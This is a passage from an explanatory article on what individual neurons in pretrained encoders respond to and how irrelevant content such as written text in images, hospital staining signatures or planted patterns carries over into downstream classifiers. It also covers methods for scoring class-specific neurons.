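# What individual neurons in general-purpose models respond to, and what that tells us about downstream tasks

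## What is a neuron in a general-purpose model, and how do other tasks use it?

A general-purpose encoder is a neural network that turns an input (a photograph, a sound clip, a sentence) into a list of numbers that many different tasks can use. Its developers train it once, on broad data. Other people then use it for jobs, called downstream tasks, that the developers may never have considered. For example, a hospital might use an encoder trained on web photographs to sort microscope slides. The network contains thousands of small computing units called neurons, each of which outputs a single number for a given input. Researchers who want to know what an encoder has learned often start by studying what its neurons respond to.

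### Pretraining and what comes out of it

Pretraining is the first, broad round of training. In supervised pretraining, people supply the right answer for every example, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights (the tunable numbers inside it) until its answers match. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) pretrained their Vision Transformer this way in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, in the largest case on 303 million images in 18,000 classes. Self-supervised pretraining needs no human labels because the answers are already in the data. Developers usually hide part of the input and train the network to predict it.

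The classic text example is Google's BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) took 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, blanked out most of those, and trained the network to recover the originals from the text on both sides. The smaller version of BERT outputs 768 numbers for each token, and another 768 for a marker at the start that stands for the whole text. Its successors, which include ModernBERT, EuroBERT and mmBERT (*NeoMME*, 2026), take longer texts and cover more languages.

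*Masked Modeling Duo* (Niizumi, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2024) applies a close variant of the same puzzle to sound. Its encoder, M2D, receives six seconds of audio as a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each frequency is at each moment, divided into a grid of 5 by 38 patches. Training hides 60 or 70% of the 190 patches, and the network predicts how a second, slowly updated copy of itself encodes the hidden part, rather than the missing sound itself. Pretraining used about two million clips, roughly 5,600 hours of audio. The finished encoder outputs 768 numbers per patch. Averaging these over time while keeping the five frequency bands separate gives 5 × 768 = 3,840 numbers per clip.

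A recent image example is Meta's *DINOv3*. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) selected 1.689 billion images from about 17 billion public Instagram pictures and added other image collections. They trained the network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture and to fill in the encodings of hidden patches. The largest model outputs 4,096 numbers for the whole image and 4,096 more for each patch.

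These numbers aren't labeled with what they represent. Number 212 of M2D's 3,840, for example, may not represent any single thing that people have a word for.

### What counts as a neuron

In a convolutional network, the older standard design for images, a neuron is a channel. Each channel has a small grid of weights, called a filter, which the network slides across the image. The filter produces one number at each location, and these numbers form a map of where its pattern appears. To get a single activation for the whole image, researchers usually take the map's maximum or average.

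Most current encoders are transformers, and there the definition takes more care. A transformer cuts its input into pieces, the tokens or patches above, and carries a running list of numbers for each piece through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. Attention moves information between pieces, and then a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each piece separately. If x is the running list for one piece, the MLP does the following:

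1. For each hidden unit i, it computes a weighted sum of the list, wᵢ · x + bᵢ.
2. It passes that sum through a nonlinear function σ, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and squashes negative ones to zero or close to it. The result is aᵢ = σ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ).
3. It multiplies each aᵢ by that unit's own output vector vᵢ, adds up the products for all units (plus a constant), and adds the total to the running list.

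The neuron is hidden unit i, and its activation aᵢ is the number step 2 produces. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) uses this definition for language models. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) applies it to protein models and writes the MLP's output as the same sum of activations times output vectors.

*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono, 2026) examines the neurons of M2D. The model has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, four times the 768 numbers in the running list, for a total of 36,864 neurons. The smaller BERT and the smallest Vision Transformer have the same number, because Dosovitskiy and colleagues copied their model's dimensions from BERT. Each neuron produces a separate activation for every piece of the input, so a six-second clip of 190 patches yields about seven million activations. Getting one number per neuron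 per clip requires some way of pooling them.

Kawamura and colleagues, like Feldhus and Kopf, count a neuron as active when its activation is above zero. This rule suits the design above, but it works less well for gated neurons, which are now common. Llama and OLMo have them, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) points out, and so does the largest DINOv3. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums, g and u, and its activation is σ(g) × u. Since u can be negative, the activation can be far below zero. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, measurements in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) show activations clustered at zero with long tails on both sides, so an above-zero rule would miss the negative tail.

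A neuron is one of a layer's hidden units, not a coordinate of the layer's output. The output is the running list, which has 768 coordinates in the running example. The function σ acts on each hidden unit separately, so the computation depends on how the layer's activity is divided into units. Nothing comparable happens to the running list. If we rotated it, mixing all 768 coordinates together, and rotated the weights that read from it and write to it to match, the network would still compute the same thing. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that the hidden units form a "privileged basis" and the running list does not.

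*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for small sets of units that could, on their own, keep the model choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". Sets built from neurons needed about a hundredth as many units as sets built from coordinates of the MLP's output.

Papers define "neuron" differently, and their neuron counts are comparable only if they use the same definition. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), uses the word for any single output dimension of any component, so one layer of BERT has 768 neurons. By that definition, the layer outputs of a 12-layer encoder contain 9,216 neurons, none of which is among the 36,864.

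A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, or of coordinates, that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. The sum of each activation multiplied by its weight measures how strongly the direction is present. A single neuron is the special case with a weight of 1 on one unit and 0 everywhere else. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested whether this special case deserves attention. It counted how many different human-labelled concepts matched at least one of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, here trained to recognise places. Replacing the channels with 256 random mixtures of them reduced the number of matched concepts by 80%, even though the mixtures held exactly the same information.

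In that network, neurons line up with nameable concepts far more often than random directions do. Well-chosen directions may do better than neurons, partly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts overlap.

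### Two routes to a downstream task

The cheaper way to reuse an encoder is to freeze it. Its weights stay as they are, and the user trains only a linear head, which computes a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here the z's are the outputs, the w's are weights that the user fits to labelled examples of the new task, and b is a constant. Suppose an encoder had only three outputs and someone wanted to detect barking dogs. Fitting might give the weights 1.5, −2.0 and 0.5, with b = −1.0. Two made-up clips then score as follows:

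| | Weight | Clip A: output | Clip A: product | Clip B: output | Clip B: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Output 2 | −2.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.2 | −2.4 |
| Output 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Constant b | | | −1.0 | | −1.0 |
| **Score** | | | **1.5** | | **−2.3** |

The logistic function converts these scores into probabilities of 0.82 and 0.09, so the head detects a dog in clip A only. A second user interested in traffic noise can fit different weights to the same six output values, say −0.5, 2.0 and 0 with b = −1.0. That head gives clip A a score of −1.0 and clip B a score of 1.2. The encoder has not changed. If two clips produce the same three outputs, no choice of weights will separate them.

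Real heads differ only in size. For a task with 50 classes, a head on M2D's 3,840 outputs has one row of weights per class, or 192,000 weights in total, compared with 86 million in the encoder. Medical researchers often use this method, partly because labelled scans are scarce. The retinal-imaging benchmark *FOCUS* (2026) fits such a head to every frozen encoder with one fixed recipe, and *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025) includes the technique among its methods for recognising dividing cells in tissue.

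The head's only input is the encoder's outputs, so the 36,864 neurons affect its score indirectly. If the head uses the running list of one piece, and we leave out the rescaling that most transformers apply at the end, a last-layer neuron that adds aᵢvᵢ to that list contributes aᵢ × (w · vᵢ) to the score. This is the neuron's activation times the dot product of its output vector vᵢ and the head's weights w. A neuron can therefore be very active for barking and still contribute nothing to a barking detector's score, if that dot product is zero. Neurons in earlier layers also affect the score through all the layers above them, so their contributions have no such short formula.

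The other route is fine-tuning. The user attaches a fresh head and then goes on training the whole network on the new task, so that the encoder's own weights move too. Devlin and colleagues recommended this for BERT, and cautioned that the 768 numbers for the start marker are not a meaningful summary of a sentence until fine-tuning has made them one. Niizumi and colleagues tried both routes on the same M2D encoder:

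| Task | Classes | Frozen, linear head | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental sounds (ESC-50) | 50 | 91.3% | 96.0% |
| Spoken command words (Speech Commands) | 35 | 96.0% | 98.4% |
| Who is speaking (VoxCeleb1) | 1,251 | 73.4% | 96.3% |

For command words, the frozen outputs already held nearly everything the task needed in a form that a weighted sum could use. For telling 1,251 speakers apart they did not, and changing the encoder made up most of the shortfall. (Some of the gain may have another cause, since the fine-tuning runs also varied the training clips at random to stretch the data.)

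The gap between frozen and fine-tuned models can be even wider. For abnormal kidneys in CT scans, *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) reports a best score of 0.605 with a frozen model and 0.840 after fine-tuning, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The comparison is not quite fair, because the fine-tuned model also received an outline of the relevant region. Freezing doesn't always reduce accuracy, either. Siméoni and colleagues kept DINOv3 frozen, trained a detection system much larger than a linear head on top of it, and beat specialised fine-tuned systems at finding objects in pictures.

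When a hundred tasks use the same frozen encoder, they share its neurons, and each neuron responds the same way to a given input whatever the task. Fine-tuning the model separately for each task produces a hundred different networks, and a description of the original model's neurons may no longer fit them.

### Two questions about neurons

A table with a row for each of the 36,864 neurons and a column for each of 50 sound classes can record how strongly each neuron responds to each class. Sajjad and colleagues use the term "Neuron Search" for methods that start from a concept to find the neurons that respond to it, which here means ranking the rows within one column. "Concept Search" methods start from a neuron to find the concept it responds to, which means comparing the cells along one row. In practice, researchers seldom have a column for every concept a neuron might respond to, so they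 often collect the inputs that activate it most and try to work out what those inputs have in common.

"Which neuron responds most to dogs?" and "What does this neuron respond to?" can have different answers. The neuron that ranks first for "dog" may respond even more strongly to "cough", so it would be wrong to label it a dog neuron. Some concepts will also have no neuron of their own, and many neurons will match none of the concepts on the list.

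Neither search shows whether the network uses the neuron identified. To test this, researchers use ablation, in which they switch a neuron off or fix it at its average and see how the network's output changes. Kawamura and colleagues set the activation to zero. Arora and colleagues mainly hold it at its mean over a dataset because zero, though simpler, may be a value that the rest of the network never receives in normal use.

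## Why does an encoder's content matter if the encoder does well on its tests?

Developers usually judge an encoder by its scores on a set of benchmark tasks. If the scores are high, it may seem unnecessary to ask what the encoder's neurons respond to. The argument for asking anyway goes like this:

1. The tests cover tasks that the developers chose. A high score shows that some weighted sum of the outputs works for those tasks.
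2. A later user fits a new head to different data. Fitting gives weight to anything in the outputs that separates the user's labelled examples, relevant or not.
3. Something that had almost no effect on the test scores can therefore decide the results of the new task.
4. Everyone who uses the encoder receives the same outputs, so one flaw can turn up in many systems.

For example, an audio encoder might represent the faint hum of one brand of recorder. This does no harm in a test on animal sounds if the hum is unrelated to the animal. Suppose a clinic later uses the encoder to detect a lung disease from coughs, and the clinic happened to record most of its sick patients with that brand. A head can then score well by detecting the hum, but it will fail when the clinic switches to another brand.

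How often this happens in practice is an empirical question.

### CLIP's multimodal neurons

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained them together on captioned images from the internet so that each image's encoding would be close to its caption's. CLIP can therefore classify images without any labelled examples ("zero-shot"). The user lists the class names, and CLIP picks the one whose encoding is closest to the image's. CLIP did well on its tests, including difficult ones with sketches and unusual renderings of objects.

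In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied what neurons respond to in RN50x4, one of CLIP's image encoders. RN50x4 is a convolutional network, so its neurons are channels. The team collected the images that activated each neuron most, and generated artificial images by adjusting pixels to increase a neuron's activation. One neuron responds to a photograph of a spider, an image of the word "spider", and the comic-book character Spider-Man. The team called such neurons multimodal, after neurons that researchers found in the human brain. The best known of those responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

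According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the research, most neurons in RN50x4 were easy to interpret. Some responded to emotions, famous people or regions of the world, and others to art styles or signs of digital editing.

Responding to the idea of a thing rather than its exact appearance probably helps CLIP with sketches and cartoons, but it also creates a weakness. A "finance" neuron responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and Goh and colleagues got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating it. Handwriting can also fool CLIP. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an apple that CLIP classified as an iPod because of a note reading "iPod". Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack and confirmed that it works with linear heads as well as zero-shot classification. A linear head doesn't use the text encoder, so the problem must be in the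 image encoder's outputs. Ordinary test photographs seldom contain a word that contradicts the picture, so an encoder can have this flaw and still score well.

The team also found a neuron that linked the Middle East with terrorism and another that responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI expected such offensive associations to remain in systems built on CLIP, whether or not users fine-tuned it. Looking at neurons did not reveal everything, because CLIP could often recognise photographs of San Francisco but the team found no San Francisco neuron.

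Later models still have the weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies typographic attacks on household robots, cites a benchmark called SCAM that tested 99 vision-language models. Misleading text reduced their accuracy by 26% on average. *Dyslexify* (2025) traced the problem in CLIP's transformer versions to certain attention heads in the second half of the network. (Attention heads are parallel units within a transformer's attention step and are unrelated to linear heads.) Switching off these heads improved accuracy on images with misleading text by up to 22.06% and reduced it on normal images by less than 1%. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of up to 46.9% across five CLIP variants, with a loss of up to 1% in general accuracy. The weakness is now much easier to reduce, but someone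 has to know about it and choose to do so.

Many chatbots that accept images use a CLIP encoder as their visual component. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) applied a similar repair to the encoders in several of these chatbots, which then answered questions about images with misleading text substantially more accurately. This supports the fourth step of the argument, since a fault in the encoder had made several chatbots less accurate.

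### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Clever Hans was a horse in early 20th-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to unintended cues in its handler's posture and expression. Machine learning researchers use the name for models that give right answers for the wrong reasons.

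In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in encoders. Their medical example used PubMedCLIP, an existing version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and captions. To imitate the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when there were few scans of infected patients, they combined 535 chest X-rays from a public GitHub collection, 342 of them COVID-positive, with 2,597 older negative scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then trained a classifier on PubMedCLIP's outputs for these scans.

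The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy on the test set, averaged over the two classes. It got every NIH scan right. On the GitHub scans alone its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the negative scans (about 10 of 25) as COVID-19. With so few scans the exact rate is uncertain, but the gap between the two sources is large.

To find out why, the team used BiLRP, a method that takes two images with similar encodings and traces the similarity back through the network to the pairs of image regions responsible for it. For pairs of COVID-positive scans, these regions contained text that someone had added to the X-rays. CLIP's sensitivity to writing had carried over into a medical version and then into a diagnostic classifier. The training data also contributed to the problem. Every positive scan came from GitHub and most negative ones came from the NIH, so any cue that distinguished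 the two sources helped the classifier separate positive from negative scans during training.

The same team tested encoders on ordinary photographs, where they could compare them more directly. They fitted linear heads to distinguish 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. They then repeated the truck test with a logo added to every image, and the fish test with only images that contained people, after rebalancing the classes. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are self-supervised encoders trained to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture.

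| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| CLIP, text channels removed | 85.2% | 85.0% | – | – |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised network | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo lowered CLIP's performance but barely affected the other models. The second row shows the results after the team removed the channels in an early layer that responded most strongly to text, which eliminated nearly all of the loss.

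For the fish images, BiLRP showed that all three self-supervised encoders based their similarities on the people in the pictures and hardly used the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this mainly to the training methods. A person in the middle of a photograph appears in most crops of it, so SimCLR and Barlow Twins can match the crops by encoding the person. CLIP has to match images with captions, and faces and writing help with that. Barlow Twins did better than SimCLR on the original fish test but worse on the harder one, so a user whose pictures mostly had people in them would have chosen the wrong encoder by relying on the original scores.

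### Hospital signatures in pathology encoders

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin, stained slices of tissue. Laboratories cut, stain and scan these slices differently, which leaves a visible signature that has no medical meaning. Several teams have tested whether pathology encoders represent this signature.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, took 2,000 image patches of five cancer types from five medical centres and fitted linear heads to the outputs of frozen encoders. With Phikon-v2, a head could identify the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%. With UNI, the figures were 95.6% and 71.3%. The ten pathology foundation models they tested all represented the centre strongly.

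*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 encoders on PathoROB, a larger benchmark with data from 34 centres, and found weaknesses in all of them. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the team work, reports that the hospital could be identified with 88–98% accuracy. It also describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital the classifier had associated with healthy tissue.

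Encoding the hospital may do harm because a head may be unable to ignore it, even though a self-supervised encoder is supposed to capture real differences between images. de Jong and colleagues gave two reasons for this concern. First, the patches that a linear head misclassified tended to be the ones that a simpler method, which copies the label of the most similar patches, got wrong because those similar patches came from the same hospital. This suggests that hospital similarity affects linear heads too, although a correlation between errors can't prove it. Second, hospitals treat different kinds of patients, so the directions that represent the hospital probably overlap with those that represent disease, and removing one would then damage the other.

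Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, provide a more direct test. For each image tile, they measured two average distances between encodings:

- D₁ is the distance to the five nearest tiles from the same hospital with the other diagnosis.
- D₂ is the distance to the five nearest tiles from other hospitals with the same diagnosis.

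They left out tiles from the same slide and computed

margin = (D₁ − D₂) / (D₁ + D₂)

A positive margin means that diagnosis matters more than hospital around that tile. On Camelyon, a dataset of 20,400 tiles with and without tumour, the median margin of the 20 encoders ranged from −0.44 to 0.20. At 0.20, tiles from the same hospital with a different diagnosis are 1.5 times as far away as tiles with the same diagnosis, while at −0.44, the tiles with the same diagnosis are about 2.6 times as far away as the others.

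Comparing encoders on tumour detection alone can miss differences between them. A nearest-neighbour classifier separated tumour from normal tissue with 97.1% accuracy using either CONCH or Hibou-L, but the median margin was 0.20 for CONCH and −0.44 for Hibou-L.

Grisi and colleagues then trained linear heads on a series of datasets in which the correlation between hospital and diagnosis increased from none to perfect. Encoders with higher margins lost less accuracy. On test images from hospitals represented in the training data, the rank correlation between margin and retained accuracy was 0.88 to 0.93 across three benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On images from new hospitals, it was 0.64 to 0.85. This is good evidence that a head will use irrelevant content when that content predicts the diagnosis in its training data. But the team introduced the correlation deliberately,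 so the experiment doesn't show how large the losses are in ordinary clinical datasets.

The problem seems hard to avoid. A nearest-neighbour classifier identified the hospital with 91.2% accuracy even when it used encodings from DINOv2-B, which was pretrained on everyday photographs. Standardising the stain colours and correcting the encodings for hospital differences did not remove the losses, according to the account of the PathoROB work in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). Some recent work changes the encoder itself. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) further trains ten pathology encoders, and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses matched images of tissue under different stains and scanners.

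### Can careful users protect themselves with better data?

A user who knows about these problems might try to correct the encoder's flaws by building a balanced dataset for the new task. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this works on image networks that are small by current standards.

They first explained why a bias could survive. Take a model that computes a score w · x from an input x and converts it into a probability with the logistic function σ. If the correct label is y, each step of further training changes the weights w by a multiple of

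(σ(w · x) − y) x

Every change to w is therefore a multiple of some input from the new task. Suppose a direction v represents an irrelevant feature that never appears in the new data, so v · x = 0 for every x. Then training never changes w · v, and the model remains exactly as sensitive to the feature. A frozen deep encoder has a similar problem, though the details differ. The feature still changes the encoder's outputs, and the new head's training data contains no examples from which it could learn to ignore that change.

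In the main experiment, the team added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large labelled photo collection, and pretrained a network on the result. They then adapted it to new tasks whose training images had no squares. When they added the square to test images, the adapted models misclassified more of them than models pretrained without the squares did. The effect was weaker after fine-tuning than with a frozen encoder. They also tried to remove the bias by adding yellow squares to random images in every class of the new training data. This worked when they fine-tuned the whole network, but only partly when the encoder was frozen.

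The same happened with a more realistic bias. The team pretrained a network to tell old faces from young ones on data with 4,000 old men, 1,000 young men, 1,000 old women and 4,000 young women. They froze it and fitted a new head to pictures of women only, half young and half old. The resulting model was still more likely to call a man old, and adding a balanced set of men to the new data did not fix this.

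Biases that nobody planted also transferred. Networks pretrained on ordinary ImageNet associate yellow circles with tennis balls. After these networks were adapted to CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes that don't include tennis balls, a yellow circle still skewed their predictions. It didn't skew the predictions of networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

These results are strongest for frozen encoders. When Salman and colleagues repeated the yellow-square experiment with other network designs, most of the fine-tuned models were fairly resistant. A later section covers how fine-tuning affects the neurons.

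### Is it enough to test on the new task?

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that each user only needs to test the finished system on its intended task, without looking inside the encoder. If the system works there, the argument goes, it doesn't matter what else the encoder represents.

Relying on test results alone is reasonable when the use is known and the user has labelled data from the conditions in which the system will operate. In the COVID-19 example, anyone who knew where the scans came from could have found the problem by computing accuracy separately for each source. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* recommends planning tests around the priorities of the particular task. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours with controlled changes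 of stain and scanner. Several still performed well, particularly when the training data included a few slides with different staining. Relying on an irrelevant cue also won't reduce accuracy if the cue stays reliable for as long as the system is in use.

Good test results are much less reassuring when the test data share the flaw of the training data. The overall figure of 88.6% in the COVID-19 example came from a proper test on patients the classifier had not seen, and it still hid the false alarms. A user who doesn't know that the data came from two sources has no reason to split the results by source.

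Conditions can also change after the test. Kauffmann and colleagues examined PatchCore, which finds manufacturing defects by encoding images of new products with a fixed pretrained network and comparing the encodings with those of flawless products. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.92. The score fell to 0.85 when the team switched to a better method of shrinking the images, because PatchCore had been relying partly on fine-grained noise that the new method smoothed out. Blurring all images before they entered the network raised the score to 0.97 with the old method and 0.96 with the new one.

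Sometimes users have no labelled data to test on, which is common with rare diseases and is often why they use CLIP zero-shot. Even if every user could run a good test, each would have to find and fix the same flaw separately, which is why Kauffmann and colleagues favour correcting the encoder.

Correcting an encoder requires knowing what is wrong with it, and some methods of finding out require more prior information than others. Grisi and colleagues' margin can only measure the influence of hospitals if someone has recorded which hospital each slide came from. BiLRP exposed PubMedCLIP's reliance on text without any record of where the scans came from, although the team still had to choose pairs of images to compare and recognise the text as irrelevant. Researchers can also search an encoder's neurons for such flaws, and they can start before anyone has chosen a downstream task.

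## How do you find the neurons that respond to a given class?

To find the neurons that respond to dogs, researchers start with inputs that people have labelled, such as sound clips marked "dog", "cough", "train" or "rain". They run every clip through the encoder, record the activations, and score each neuron by how closely its activations follow the "dog" label. Researchers use several such scores, which often select different neurons because "responds to dogs" can mean several things.

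The scores also depend on how researchers pool a neuron's activations over the tokens or patches of an input. Suppose a neuron fires (has an activation above zero) on a random 5% of patches. If it counts as active for a clip when it fires on at least one patch, it will be active for more than 99.9% of M2D's 190-patch clips, whatever they contain.

### The entropy of firing rates

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a score that others have since applied to programming languages, emotions and sounds. They called it LAPE, for language activation probability entropy. They ran Wikipedia text in up to seven languages, 100 million tokens for each, through models such as LLaMA-2, and did the following for every neuron:

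1. For each language k, they computed the firing rate pₖ, the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero.
2. They divided each rate by the sum of all the rates, qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + …), so that the results add up to 1.
3. They computed the entropy H = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + …).

Low entropy means that the neuron's firing is concentrated on one or a few languages. The method works the same way for sounds. For example, a neuron might fire for 60% of dog clips and for 5% of clips in each of three other classes. Dividing each rate by their sum, 0.75, gives 0.80 for dogs and 0.067 for each of the other classes. The entropy is then 0.72 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). A neuron that fired equally often for all four classes would have an entropy of ln 4 = 1.39 nats, and one that fired for a single class would have an entropy of 0.

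If the neuron fired a tenth as often, with rates of 0.06, 0.005, 0.005 and 0.005, step 2 would remove the difference and the entropy would again be 0.72. A neuron that fires only once in the whole dataset gets an entropy of 0, the lowest possible. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) describes inactive neurons as ones that "achieve low entropy trivially". LAPE therefore needs a separate filter for activity. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, and also required a firing rate above the 95th percentile of all firing rates for at least one language. In the largest LLaMA-2 model, that meant a rate above 0.515. The original neuron in the example would pass this filter, but the less active version would not.

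About 23,000 of that model's 2.29 million neurons passed the filter. A neuron belongs to every language for which its rate exceeds the threshold, so the lists for the seven languages add up to about 34,500 entries, an average of 1.5 languages per neuron. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to each.

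The audio version is AAPE, audio activation probability entropy, which Kawamura and colleagues used on M2D. The firing rate is now the share of a class's clips, rather than of its tokens, for which the neuron is active. They then applied three filters:

1. Drop the 5% of neurons that are least active.
2. Of the rest, keep those with the lowest entropy: the lowest 2% for two datasets with about 50 varied sound classes each, and the lowest 1% for the others.
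3. Assign a neuron to a class if its firing rate for that class is in the top 5%.

A "class-specific" neuron can be assigned to more than one class. A 1% cut leaves at most 369 of M2D's 36,864 neurons. On speech recordings in six languages, the method assigned an average of 199 neurons to each language, or about 1,195 assignments in total, so the average selected neuron must have been assigned to at least three of the six languages.

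The results also depend on the choice of cut-offs, as *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) warns. Zhang and colleagues (2026) revise the score to include activity in the ranking, by subtracting a multiple of the neuron's highest firing rate from its entropy.

Adjustments of this kind don't help when the above-zero rule itself loses the information. A neuron might have a positive activation for every language but a much larger one for French, or a negative activation for every language but the most negative one for English. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) handles such cases by comparing a neuron's full distributions of activations for each pair of languages. It measures the area the two distributions share, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they never overlap, and selects a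 neuron when one language, or a small group, overlaps little with all the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, this method found 2,972 neurons for single languages and LAPE found 4,587, but only 989 were on both lists. Between 63% and 72% of the English neurons found by the distribution-based method had a negative average activation on English text, so a score based on positive firing could not have found them.

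For gated neurons, most studies apply the above-zero rule to the first factor, σ(g), rather than to the full activation, σ(g) × u. According to the same paper, the first factor is positive about a quarter of the time, at rates that vary by language. The product is positive about half the time in every language, so there is very little difference between languages for entropy to measure.

### Differences between firing rates

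Other scores subtract firing rates instead of dividing them. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) compares two of these with entropy and the plain firing rate. One is the distance between a neuron's rate for a class and its average rate over all classes. The other is the gap between its highest and second-highest class rates, assigned to the class with the highest. The dog neuron above scores 0.41 and 0.55 on these measures, while its quiet copy scores 0.041 and 0.055, so these measures need no extra filter for activity.

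The team used each score to pick the top 0.5% of neurons for each emotion in three models that answer questions about speech, then switched those neurons off. With the two difference scores, accuracy on the chosen emotion fell by 12 to 15 percentage points, while the average change on other emotions was never more than 2 points. With the plain firing rate, one model lost about 35 points on the chosen emotion and just as much on the others, presumably because the neurons that fire most for anger also fire most for everything else. Picking neurons by entropy produced a clear emotion-specific effect in only one of the three models, and that effect was smaller.

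For languages, by contrast, Tang and colleagues found that switching off the neurons selected by entropy mostly harmed the intended language. One possible reason is that many firing rates change a lot between languages but only slightly between emotions, so the lowest entropies for emotions belong to neurons that rarely fire. Whatever the cause, a score that works for one kind of class may not work for another.

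### One neuron as a classifier

It's also possible to treat each neuron as a complete, if crude, classifier. Sort all the inputs from the highest activation to the lowest and check whether the class's members come first. The usual measure is average precision (AP):

AP = (1/P) × the sum, over the P members of the class, of the precision at each member's rank

Precision at rank r is the share of the top r inputs that belong to the class. If there are three dog clips and a neuron ranks them first, second and fifth, the precisions at those ranks are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, and their average, AP, is 0.87. A perfect ranking gives 1. AP depends only on the order of the inputs, so it works for negative activations and needs no rule about what counts as firing.

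Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, called a neuron an "expert" for a concept if its AP exceeded a threshold. They used each neuron's maximum activation over the tokens of a sentence and tested 1,641 concepts, each with 100 to 1,000 sentences that contained it and a similar range that did not. They examined 221,184 units in RoBERTa-Large, a successor of BERT, including the outputs of attention and MLP blocks. At a threshold of 0.95, concepts that depended on a word's sense had a median of seven experts.

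An AP score is hard to interpret without the share of positive examples, because a neuron that ranks inputs at random has an AP of about that share. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025), whose method is also called ExpertLens, used 400 sentences with the concept and 1,000 without it. Chance is then 400/1,400, or 0.29, so the paper's lowest threshold of 0.5 is modest but above chance. With equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, a neuron that ranks inputs at random would reach about 0.5. The researchers also repeated the search on eight random samples to check whether the choice of sentences mattered. The sets of experts overlapped by about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical sets.

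The negative examples affect what a neuron must distinguish to count as an expert. Suau and colleagues made some concepts harder by drawing the negatives from sentences that use the same word in another sense, such as "note" for a reminder and "note" in music. Far fewer of these concepts had neurons with high AP. Very diverse negatives can make the task too easy. If 1,000 negative sentences for "dog" come from 999 other concepts, only about one is about cats. A neuron that responds equally to dogs and cats then loses almost no AP on "dog" and qualifies as an expert for both.

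### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much we learn about the label, on average, from seeing the activation. For a neuron's activation a and a label b, it is

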